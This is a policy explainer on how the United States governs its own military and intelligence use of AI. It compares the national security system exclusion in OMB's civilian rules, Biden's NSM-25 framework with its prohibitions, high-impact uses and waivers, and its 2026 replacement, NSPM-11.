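# How the United States Governs Its Own Military and Intelligence Use of AI

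## Why do federal AI rules stop at national security systems?

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence, but it has two sets of rules for the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage their computers, writes the rules for civilian work such as health care, benefits and immigration. Presidents, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies write most of the rules for their own military and intelligence work, and Congress adds provisions each year in the defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

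The military rules came first. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In October 2024, President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, along with a framework that listed prohibited and high-impact uses. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and the framework on 5 June 2026 and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which puts more weight on fast adoption.

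Companies sell the same frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) to civilian and military customers. The rules for a given use depend mostly on whether the model runs inside a "national security system", a legal category that Congress created for managing and securing computers and the White House later adopted for AI.

### What counts as a national security system

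The current definition of a national security system dates from 2014 and is in the information-security chapter of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. It can apply to any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on the agency's behalf, so both a government server and a vendor's cloud can qualify. A system qualifies in one of two ways.

The first way a system can qualify is by function. It qualifies if its operation or use involves intelligence activities, code-making or code-breaking for national security, the command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission, but Congress excluded routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from this category.

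The second way is by secrecy. A system qualifies, whatever it does, if the procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

The exception for routine administration applies only to the "critical to the mission" test, so a payroll system that is classified at all times is still a national security system. That test requires a system to be *critical* to a mission, while the intelligence test requires only that it *involve* intelligence activities, and Congress set no minimum degree of involvement.

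The list is much older than the AI rules that now depend on it, as is the practice of exempting national security systems from civilian rules. Congress used nearly the same five functions in 1981, when the Warner Amendment exempted certain defence computers from the ordinary law on government computer purchases. The functions appear again in the U.S. Code's *Applicability to National Security Systems* (2023), which sets these systems apart from the general law on managing federal information technology.

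### Who has authority over these systems

For ordinary federal computers, the director of OMB sets information-security policy and the Secretary of Homeland Security carries it out day to day. Homeland Security can order agencies to fix a vulnerability, for example, or search their networks for intruders.

Congress exempted national security systems from most of this oversight. Under the U.S. Code, the OMB director only oversees whether agencies comply with the chapter for those systems and reports to Congress each year. Homeland Security's emergency directives do not apply to them.

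A further provision transfers OMB's policy-setting power to the Secretary of Defense for systems that the Pentagon or its contractors run and whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission. It transfers the same power to the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence community's equivalent systems. The systems need not meet the definition of a national security system, so the Pentagon also sets the security standards for a good deal of sensitive but unclassified computing.

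The chapter deals with whether an outsider can read, alter or disable a system. None of it is AI law, and a model can pass all of those checks and still give a wrong answer. But the division of authority has started to shape AI policy. In NSPM-11 (the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026), President Trump used it to decide who must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Secretary of War must do so for the Pentagon's systems, the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence community's, and agency heads for national security systems elsewhere.

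### What OMB leaves out, and what it asks of everyone else

OMB issued its first full set of AI rules for agencies, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) "does not cover AI" that serves as part of a national security system. Under a new director, OMB replaced it a year later with M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) kept that sentence word for word. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), exempts "AI acquired for use as a component" of such a system.

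The footnotes to the exclusion did change. Young told agencies that a national security memorandum on AI was coming. Vought did not mention that memorandum (NSM-25), though it had been in force for five months when he wrote. He referred agencies to the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09.

OMB also makes exemptions by organisation. M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence community, and under M-25-21 its members are only "encouraged" to follow the risk practices that other agencies must follow. The Pentagon's exemption is much narrower. It does not have to list its individual AI uses, but it must follow the risk practices for AI outside national security systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts only the intelligence community from having to report and publish waivers of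 those practices.

Civilian agencies' three main duties are to keep an inventory of their AI uses, send it to OMB every year and publish a version of it. For 2025, OMB required agencies to submit by 22 December and publish by 28 January 2026. It let them report twenty common uses, such as scheduling meetings or drafting documents, as a group.

Agencies must also assess "high-impact" AI before using it. Vought defined this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. A use remains high-impact even if a human signs off. The agency must test the system and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs, and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment,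 and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, let the people affected appeal.

The third duty is to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that does not meet these practices after 3 April 2026. The 2024 memorandum had a similar rule with a deadline of 1 December 2024, according to Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on the federal budget. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice in writing if following it would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and small pilots are exempt. Each agency therefore decides whether to stop its own uses of AI, subject to OMB oversight.

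### The reasons for the exclusion, and the objection to its width

In March 2024, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) responded to public comments on its draft and gave legal reasons for excluding national security systems. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told OMB not to cover those systems and reserved them for a separate memorandum. OMB also cited the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which places no duties on the intelligence community and exempts the Pentagon from the inventory of AI use cases.

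The limits in that statute are much narrower than the exclusion. They do not explain why OMB's risk practices should not apply to national security systems at the State Department or the Pentagon. OMB attributes that part of the boundary to the president. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but OMB kept the exclusion. As Shaw (2025) points out in *The National Security Memo on AI*, Trump's own 2020 order on government AI also covered only work outside national security. The exclusion therefore seems to be a settled preference of administrations of both parties, partly supported by statute.

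People who defend that preference usually cite secrecy, speed and the president's authority as commander in chief. OMB cited none of these in its reply on this point, though the White House gave speed and the president's authority as reasons for its own policy in NSPM-11.

Secrecy is the easiest reason to accept, because a public list of what the National Security Agency (NSA) does with AI would help the people it spies on. But secrecy is only a reason not to publish, and most of what OMB requires is internal work: testing, assessment, and review by an uninvolved colleague. OMB's rules already let an agency leave a use out of its public inventory when disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy. For Pentagon uses that were within the memorandum's scope but exempt from individual listing, Young's middle course was to publish aggregate counts and compliance figures.

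In its memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. The complaint has some merit, since impact assessments take time that a war may not allow. But it is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's order for a governance policy for national security systems, which is supposed to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate. The White House apparently thinks much of the civilian approach could work for those systems.

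The argument from command authority is that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so outside rules should not interfere with lawful orders. This is a serious argument against some statutes and against vendors who want a veto over missions. But it does little to justify exempting national security systems from OMB's rules, because OMB is part of the president's own office and the president can change its memoranda at will.

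The main objection is that the definition is too broad. Several commenters on OMB's November 2023 draft said an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and that this could shield AI used in law enforcement and immigration. Others wanted OMB to cover systems shared by civilian and intelligence agencies, except when an intelligence agency was using them. OMB rejected these proposals. It answered that federal law limits the grounds for designating a system as a national security system, and that agencies would not do so lightly because the designation brings strict cybersecurity controls.

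That answer seems only partly convincing. The controls make the label burdensome, which should discourage casual use. But they protect the system from intruders and do nothing for people it wrongly flags. The agency that applies the label would also benefit from the exemption. Still, the commenters described a possible misuse, and OMB's reply records no actual case. The worry is most plausible at a department such as Homeland Security, which does intelligence work alongside border and immigration enforcement, sometimes with the same data.

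### What fills the gap

Four kinds of instrument govern AI inside national security systems. The table ranks them by legal force, or roughly how hard they are for the government to ignore.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as an NDAA provision | The whole executive branch, including the president | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto; a court, if the provision is unconstitutional |
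| Contract clause | The agency and the vendor that signed | Both parties by agreement; the agency alone can usually end the contract |
| Presidential memorandum | Executive agencies | The president or any successor, by signature |
| Departmental directive | One department's staff | The head of the department, or the president by order |

Statute comes first. NSPM-11 requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so an act of Congress prevails where the two conflict. Congress can also attach funding and reporting duties to its rules.

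The contract clause is stronger than a memorandum in one sense. A vendor can sue the government over a breach, whereas NSPM-11 by its own terms creates no right that anyone can enforce. But a clause covers only one vendor's product and lasts only as long as the contract, and a president can order agencies to stop buying from the company. It also depends on the vendor wanting the restriction.

A presidential memorandum applies far more broadly and is far easier to revoke. Presidents can revoke a predecessor's memoranda without asking Congress, and Shaw notes that they can also informally tell agencies to stop carrying one out before they sign anything. NSM-25 lasted a little over nineteen months, and its one-sentence repeal left a gap in coverage. The framework that came with NSM-25, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, had placed every federal use of AI under either OMB's memorandum or the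 framework itself. With the framework gone, coverage of national security uses depended on the new policy that President Trump had ordered within ninety days.

Directives are at the bottom of the table because the head of the department, the person they constrain most, can rewrite them. The president can also order a rewrite, as NSPM-11 did for Directive 3000.09. In daily practice, a directive may still matter more than anything above it, since it is the document that programme managers and officers work from.

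OMB's memoranda are about as easy to replace as a president's, and M-24-10 lasted barely a year. But the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance and keep it up to date, and requires agencies to publish compliance plans, a cycle that runs until 2036. A future OMB director could weaken the civilian rules a great deal but could not lawfully drop them altogether.

### Do foreign or state laws reach further?

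The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the best-known general law on AI, has a similar exemption. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private firm. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which limited its legislators' power to regulate these systems.

The word "exclusively" makes the European exclusion narrower than the American one in at least one respect. A system that serves both an intelligence service and a civilian office remains subject to the EU AI Act for its civilian purpose. Under the American definition, a shared system that "involves intelligence activities" can fall entirely outside OMB's rules. Commenters made a similar complaint in 2023.

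The most relevant U.S. laws outside the federal government are state laws on the developers of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

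A company might alter such a model for the Pentagon, perhaps by training it further on classified material or removing refusals that interfere with military work. Read literally, the act could treat delivering the altered model as releasing a substantially modified version. But the act also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The company's general framework would remain public and binding, but California would probably learn almost nothing about the classified version.

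The frontier laws in New York and Illinois also regulate developers, not the federal agencies that use the models. The Constitution bars states from directly regulating the federal government's operations, however a law is drafted. A state can, within limits, regulate a company that is a federal contractor, but it cannot tell a combatant command how to use what it has bought.

### One model in four places

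Suppose that four federal bodies license the same commercial language model.

A **veterans' hospital** uses the model to suggest diagnoses from patient records. Vought listed patient diagnosis and treatment among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, so the Department of Veterans Affairs has to test the model, complete the impact assessment, monitor results and give patients a route to human review where appropriate. The department also lists the use in the public inventory. If the solicitation came out on or after 30 September 2025, M-25-22 applies to the purchase, and the contract must bar the vendor from training its commercial models on the hospital's non-public data without consent. If the hospital used the model only to draft newsletters, it could report that use as part of a group and skip most of these steps.

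At an **immigration office**, officials use the model to score the risk that visa or asylum applicants pose. This use is also on the presumed high-impact list, so the same duties apply. The agency may keep sensitive details out of its public inventory but must publish the rest. The broad definition of a national security system could affect this deployment most. If the department moved the scoring into a system it shares with its intelligence staff and designated that system as a national security system, none of these duties would apply, although the applicants and the consequences for them would be the same.

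The NSA uses the model to summarise intercepted messages. OMB's rules do not apply, both because the system involves intelligence activities and because the NSA belongs to the intelligence community. Even a recruiting tool on an unclassified NSA network would be exempt from the testing and assessment duties. The interception work is still subject to NSPM-11, which forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It is also subject to the intelligence community's own principles and directives, the vendor's contract terms, and surveillance law that predates the technology, chiefly the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

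Planners at a **combatant command**, a military headquarters that directs operations in a region or field such as the Middle East or cyberspace, use the model to help choose targets. M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could cause significant injury to people, but the exclusion for national security systems still applies because targeting is command and control of military forces. The planners work under NSPM-11, the Pentagon's directives, the contract, any relevant NDAA provision and the law of armed conflict. Directive 3000.09 also applies if the model is part of a weapon that can select and engage targets once someone has activated it.

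The same command might also use the model to rank applicants for a civilian desk job. Hiring is personnel management, so a hiring tool on an unclassified system would normally fall outside the definition of a national security system. OMB's testing, assessment and appeal requirements would then apply to the hiring tool but not to the targeting tool.

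## What did the October 2024 memorandum and its framework require?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and White House officials spent about a year on it. In July 2024, civil-society groups sent them a letter asking them to use M-24-10, OMB's civilian AI rules, as the baseline. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, published the letter. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024.

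The White House released two documents that day. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave agencies more than 80 assignments, by Shaw's count, and had a classified annex, mainly on adversaries' use of AI. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set the limits on what agencies could do with AI.

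The memorandum was mostly about frontier models, while the framework applied to all AI in national security systems, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The framework was also easier to amend, because a committee of deputy department heads could change it without a new presidential memorandum. Neither document gave anyone a right to sue or applied to the president's executive office.

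### The memorandum's three aims

Biden wanted the United States to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to shape international rules.

The memorandum directed agencies to keep the US lead in AI by easing visas for skilled foreigners, speeding up permits for data centres and their power supply, and protecting AI companies from foreign spies. This part also covered the testing of private frontier models.

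Discussing AI adoption in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, national security adviser Jake Sullivan (2024) warned that America could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, which then had to recommend changes to the purchasing rules.

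The memorandum gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting American norms abroad, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, a non-binding statement that more than fifty countries had endorsed.

### Prohibited uses

The framework barred any use of AI that broke domestic or international law. It also listed nine specific prohibitions. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

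- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised legal rights such as free speech or assembly;
- unlawfully restrict free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
- infer a person's emotions from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason, such as looking after the health of consenting staff;
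- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country;
- circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without a clear warning to readers;
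- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The scope of the prohibitions depended heavily on their qualifiers. Agencies could still use AI to estimate civilian casualties if they tested and supervised it. The two clauses containing "unlawfully" banned only what was already illegal.

Civil-liberties lawyers objected most to the word "solely" in the first prohibition. In expert reactions collected that week by Just Security, an online journal of national security law, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that agencies easily get around such limits by citing another reason, however vague, for their interest in a person. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center made the same criticism. The objection is strong because intelligence officers rarely have only one reason to look at someone. The nuclear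 and immigration clauses were much firmer.

### High-impact uses

A use of AI counted as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition.

The White House also told agencies to presume that certain uses were high-impact. These included tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a terrorist or insider threat, and determining immigration status. The presumption also covered work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons, malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight, and finished intelligence analysis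 produced by AI alone.

Some of these entries covered permitted uses that were close to prohibited ones. For example, an agency could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, but AI could significantly influence the decision if the agency followed the safeguards for high-impact uses.

The list also included examples from M-24-10, such as facial recognition and social media monitoring. These automatically counted as high-impact only when the activity took place in the United States, affected "U.S. persons" (chiefly citizens and permanent residents) or concerned immigration. Monitoring foreigners abroad for other purposes did not automatically count.

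The framework had no general entry for choosing military targets. A targeting aid would probably have met the broad definition, because its output could put lives at risk, but the agency had to decide whether it did. The framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 for AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

A separate category covered AI that significantly shaped decisions about government staff, such as hiring, promotion, dismissal and medical diagnosis. Department heads could add to any of these lists and had to publish their additions, with classified annexes where necessary.

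### The minimum practices

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying minimum practices to high-impact AI. They had to write a risk and impact assessment for each use, covering its purpose, expected benefits and possible failures. They also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

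The assessment also had to cover data, including its source, its suitability for the task, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If an agency could not see a commercial model's training data, it had to get a sufficient description from the vendor. Patel thought the practices broadly resembled OMB's and welcomed the added data requirement.

The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions and check for unlawful discrimination. It also needed an evaluation by someone not directly involved in developing the system, though only "to the extent practicable". Operators needed training in how the system could fail and how to avoid relying on it too much. Someone had to be clearly accountable for decisions that used AI. After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring the system, review it periodically and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

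The framework gave federal employees more protection than anyone else. Agencies had to notify them when AI informed an adverse decision about their job, medical diagnosis or access to classified information, and offer human review where practicable.

### Chief AI Officers, boards and waivers

Each agency had until 23 December 2024 to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI governance board, if it did not already have them. The officer or a designee chaired the board, whose members came from offices such as legal, privacy, cybersecurity, budget and the agency's main operations. Agencies also had to train staff who built, approved or used AI, and to update their whistleblower protections.

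Every year, each agency had to list its high-impact uses of AI, describe their benefits and risks, and send the inventory to the president's national security adviser. OMB's civilian rules require a public version, but the framework did not.

Only the Chief AI Officer could waive a minimum practice, and only for a specific system. The officer first had to consult privacy and civil-liberties officials or other relevant staff, then explain in writing why the practice would unacceptably impede critical operations, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. OMB's rules also allow waivers on the first ground. A waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable. The officer had to report it to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not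 the reasons for them. The framework had no procedure for waiving a prohibition.

CSIS noted that this gave Chief AI Officers considerably more power. It also gave them conflicting jobs, since they had to promote AI and remove barriers to it while overseeing compliance and deciding on waivers. The framework even suggested them as possible independent evaluators. The duty to report waivers was a real check, but the reports went to the president's own staff.

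### A watchlist model, step by step

If an intelligence office at the Department of Homeland Security wanted a model to search travel and intelligence records and suggest names for a terrorist watchlist, the system would have been a national security system under the framework because it involves intelligence activities.

The office would first check the prohibitions, which barred it from using the model to flag people solely for attending a protest or to infer their religion from face images alone, and from letting it make the final decision to refuse someone entry. Suggesting names for a watchlist was not prohibited, but labelling someone a suspected terrorist was presumed high-impact if the label could affect their liberty, job or ability to enter the country.

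The assessment would have to compare the model with the alternatives, such as analysts using ordinary database searches. If the model screened a million travellers, ten of whom were real threats, and wrongly flagged one in every thousand innocent people, it would flag about a thousand innocent people and at most ten dangerous ones. The office would have to document this and weigh it against the benefits, but the framework set no maximum error rate, so the agency would decide how many false alarms were too many.

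The office would next test the model under realistic conditions, perhaps in a pilot alongside the existing process, and check whether it made more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others. If practicable, someone outside the development team would evaluate it. The office would train its analysts to question the model's suggestions and make clear who was accountable for each name put forward. Once the model was in use, the office would monitor its errors, review it periodically and include it in the annual inventory.

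If officials feared an imminent attack and wanted to use an AI model before testing was finished, the Chief AI Officer could waive the testing requirement for up to a year. The ban on targeting people solely for protesting would still apply.

A traveller flagged by mistake would probably not be told about any of this. The agency had to tell an employee if AI had informed a decision to deny them access to classified information, but it had no similar duty to the traveller. Toomey called the lack of notice and redress for people outside government "a huge hole". The framework's closest provision was a list of tasks that agencies "should" consider giving to their oversight officials, including making sure that the agency could investigate and remedy complaints about AI.

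### Testing private frontier models

The framework governed how agencies used AI. NSM-25 separately addressed what private companies' frontier models might enable others to do, and divided testing of those models among several bodies.

| Who tested | What for | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons; autonomous malicious behaviour; automated development of other models with such abilities | Tests of at least two models before release, by 22 April 2025 |
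| NSA, through its AI Security Center | How far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations (classified tests) | A testing capability by 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological risks (classified and unclassified tests) | A testing capability by 21 February 2025 and initial evaluations by 22 April |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Chemical and biological threats (classified tests) | A plan for future tests by 22 May 2025 |

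Agencies had to share their test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If testers found that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year.

Companies took part in testing voluntarily. The institute's duty to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", and NSM-25 gave it no power to demand a model or delay a release. Some companies had agreed to testing before NSM-25 came out. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make such commitments binding. An official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

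The agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, was responsible for deciding whether it was fit for national security use. A model could therefore pass the institute's tests for dangerous capabilities without anyone having checked whether it was reliable enough to analyse intelligence.

### Too little oversight, or too many rules?

Most of the criticism in the days after the release came from people who wanted stronger oversight. *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024) reported that the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thought the memorandum relied too much on agencies to police themselves.

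In Just Security, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, noted that agencies had to report to the president or his national security adviser but not to Congress. She suggested that the National Security Council lead a review of high-impact operations across agencies and set a high bar for waivers. Brianna Rosen, a former council official, objected in the same publication to the lack of a mandatory outside oversight board, particularly if intelligence agencies were to oversee their own waivers.

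Patel questioned whether internal checks would work. She wrote that Homeland Security's privacy and civil-rights offices had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She thought the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, could serve as a model for outside review.

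These objections seem right about the design, but the framework was still a substantial step. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, doubted that security agencies would use AI responsibly, but he thought the two documents protected people more forcefully than they had to.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, supported guardrails but warned that China would not observe them. He wanted the White House to keep reviewing the lists so that they did not "unduly" limit national security uses. R Street's *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* also stressed that the guidance must not let the United States fall behind. These criticisms were much milder than the Trump administration's later charge of bureaucracy. Bill Drexel of the Center for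 a New American Security, a defence think tank, thought the memorandum put too much weight on expensive frontier models when many of the most useful military applications of AI had little to do with them.

Sullivan answered the worry about speed by arguing that "uncertainty breeds caution", because officials hesitate to use a tool when they do not know whether it is safe. He compared the framework to early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster. CSIS added that clear rules reassure staff who fear breaking regulations they do not know about.

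This argument is plausible for clear rules, such as the bans on AI-only immigration decisions and on taking humans out of nuclear decisions. It is weaker for vague rules, because an officer reading "solely" or "to the extent practicable" still has to ask a lawyer. It also doesn't resolve Deeks and Rosen's objection, since an agency can be confident in its own rules and still apply them badly in secret.

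### What happened after January 2025

Patel had also warned that the rules might not survive a change of president. When President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the deadlines for appointing Chief AI Officers and setting up governance boards had passed, but those for the minimum practices and the frontier tests had not.

After revoking the 2023 executive order, Trump told officials to revise or rescind work that stemmed from it, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. Shaw had predicted that Trump would cut the provisions on bias but might keep the safety provisions because they placed no duties on companies.

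Trump left the whole memorandum formally in force for more than a year. The interviewer in Just Security's podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, recorded after OMB replaced its civilian rules in April 2025, described the memorandum as still in place.

OMB's change nevertheless made the framework's high-impact list ambiguous. The list referred to an appendix of M-24-10, which no longer applied. Other parts of the framework mentioned M-24-10's "successor policies", but the list did not, so agencies could reasonably disagree about whether facial recognition and the other examples borrowed from the appendix were still presumed high-impact.

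Outsiders cannot easily tell how far agencies followed the rules. The inventories and the reasons for waivers went to the national security adviser. The rules entitled the public only to the waiver counts, the departments' guidance and added categories, and whatever officials could release from their oversight reports. Since presidents can set aside a memorandum without formally revoking it, the fact that NSM-25 formally remains in force is weak evidence that agencies complied.

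NSM-25 asked for a first progress report, then annual reports for at least five more years. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, in its second year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

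## What has replaced the 2024 memorandum?

NSPM-11 is much shorter than the memorandum it repealed, and it leaves most of the detail to documents that agencies still had to write. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains four policy "pillars," eleven tasks with deadlines, and a list of definitions. One paragraph covers what agencies must not do with AI. For most of the other matters in the 2024 framework, President Trump ordered a separate policy, due within 90 days.

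NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which consists of the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and other agencies that use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role". The last phrase makes it broader than the 2024 framework, which applied only to AI inside national security systems. NSPM-11 could therefore cover work that an agency with a security role does on an ordinary office network, where OMB's civilian rules also apply.

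### The four pillars

The first pillar is adoption. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly. Trump told the agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers", and make the most advanced models broadly available to staff "without delay".

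The second, adaptation, is a preference for buying over building. Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from large and small suppliers. They may customise a system or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The White House also blamed NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", but the text of NSM-25 gives that charge little support. In it, President Biden asked for purchasing rules that would keep the market competitive and offer agencies a wide range of systems. The Pentagon also reached agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still formally in force.

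Under the third pillar, assurance, all AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. Agencies must test it and make sure that no vendor or adversary can switch it off or secretly alter it.

The fourth, accountability, prohibits agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

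Trump did not say which pillar prevails when two conflict. A commander who wants a new model "without delay" and a tester who needs another three months can both cite his memorandum. The 2024 framework did have a rule for high-impact uses. An agency was not supposed to use a system unless realistic testing showed that it worked and that its risks were under control.

### Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable

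Most of the technical content of NSPM-11 is in these four words. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to translate intercepted radio messages. The model is *reliable* if it performs as the agency requires under the conditions the agency has set, such as certain languages and a certain recording quality. It is *robust* if it also maintains "a level of performance" in other circumstances, such as an unfamiliar dialect or a jammed signal.

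*Steerability* is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. For example, the agency might want the model to mark doubtful passages instead of guessing at them. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's workings and results and to correct it when necessary. Staff must be able to notice bad translations and fix or withdraw the model.

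These are sensible engineering definitions, but they let the agency decide what level of performance to require. None of the four mentions harm, error rates for different groups of people, or how quickly someone must be able to step in. A watchlist model that flagged a thousand innocent travellers could meet all four if the agency had decided to tolerate that many mistakes, though the model could still be unlawful.

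The required tests also only partly match the four required properties. The assurance pillar requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to secure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Of these, only reliability is among the four properties, while confidentiality, integrity and availability are the traditional aims of computer security. Agencies must adopt AI that is steerable and controllable, but the pillar does not expressly require them to test for either. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered could close this gap, and he also told agencies to prioritise research on all four properties.

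Trump defined "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but the rest of the public text never uses the term. The classified annex or later guidance may use it. The definition omits misuse by an agency's own staff, which the 2024 framework required agencies to investigate.

### The two regimes compared

| | NSM-25 and the 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
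|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific bans, plus any use that breaks domestic or international law | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A general definition and a list of presumed cases | None; a matter for the policy due within 90 days |
| Minimum practices | Impact assessment, data checks, bias checks, operator training, human oversight, monitoring | No list of practices; four properties that all AI must have |
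| Inventories | A yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None; the coming policy must include reporting requirements |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officers could waive a minimum practice for up to a year and had to report it within three days | Only from the duty to end certain contracts, for up to a year, with a report within 30 days |
| Testing | Agencies tested their own high-impact AI; Commerce, the NSA and the Energy Department tested private frontier models with companies' consent | Agencies test the AI they adopt, with standard methods to come; no programme for testing private models' dangers to the public |
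| Who answers for failures | Agencies had to identify who assessed risks and how they would hold developers, operators and users to account | Commanders and agency heads answer for civil liberties; no named official answers for technical failure |

Some of the nine older bans have rough successors. The new ban on censoring free speech is worded more broadly than the 2024 clause, which covered only *unlawful* suppression. The new ban on unlawful surveillance mostly restates the law, though the word "unauthorized" could also cover surveillance that is legal but that nobody with the authority has approved.

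Five of the 2024 bans have no specific counterpart. They covered inferring people's emotions, inferring religion or politics from biometric data alone, letting AI make final immigration decisions, circulating intelligence analysis based only on AI output without a warning, and removing the human from nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Its repeal of the five bans did not make these uses lawful where another rule forbids them, but an agency lawyer who wants to stop one can no longer cite a presidential prohibition.

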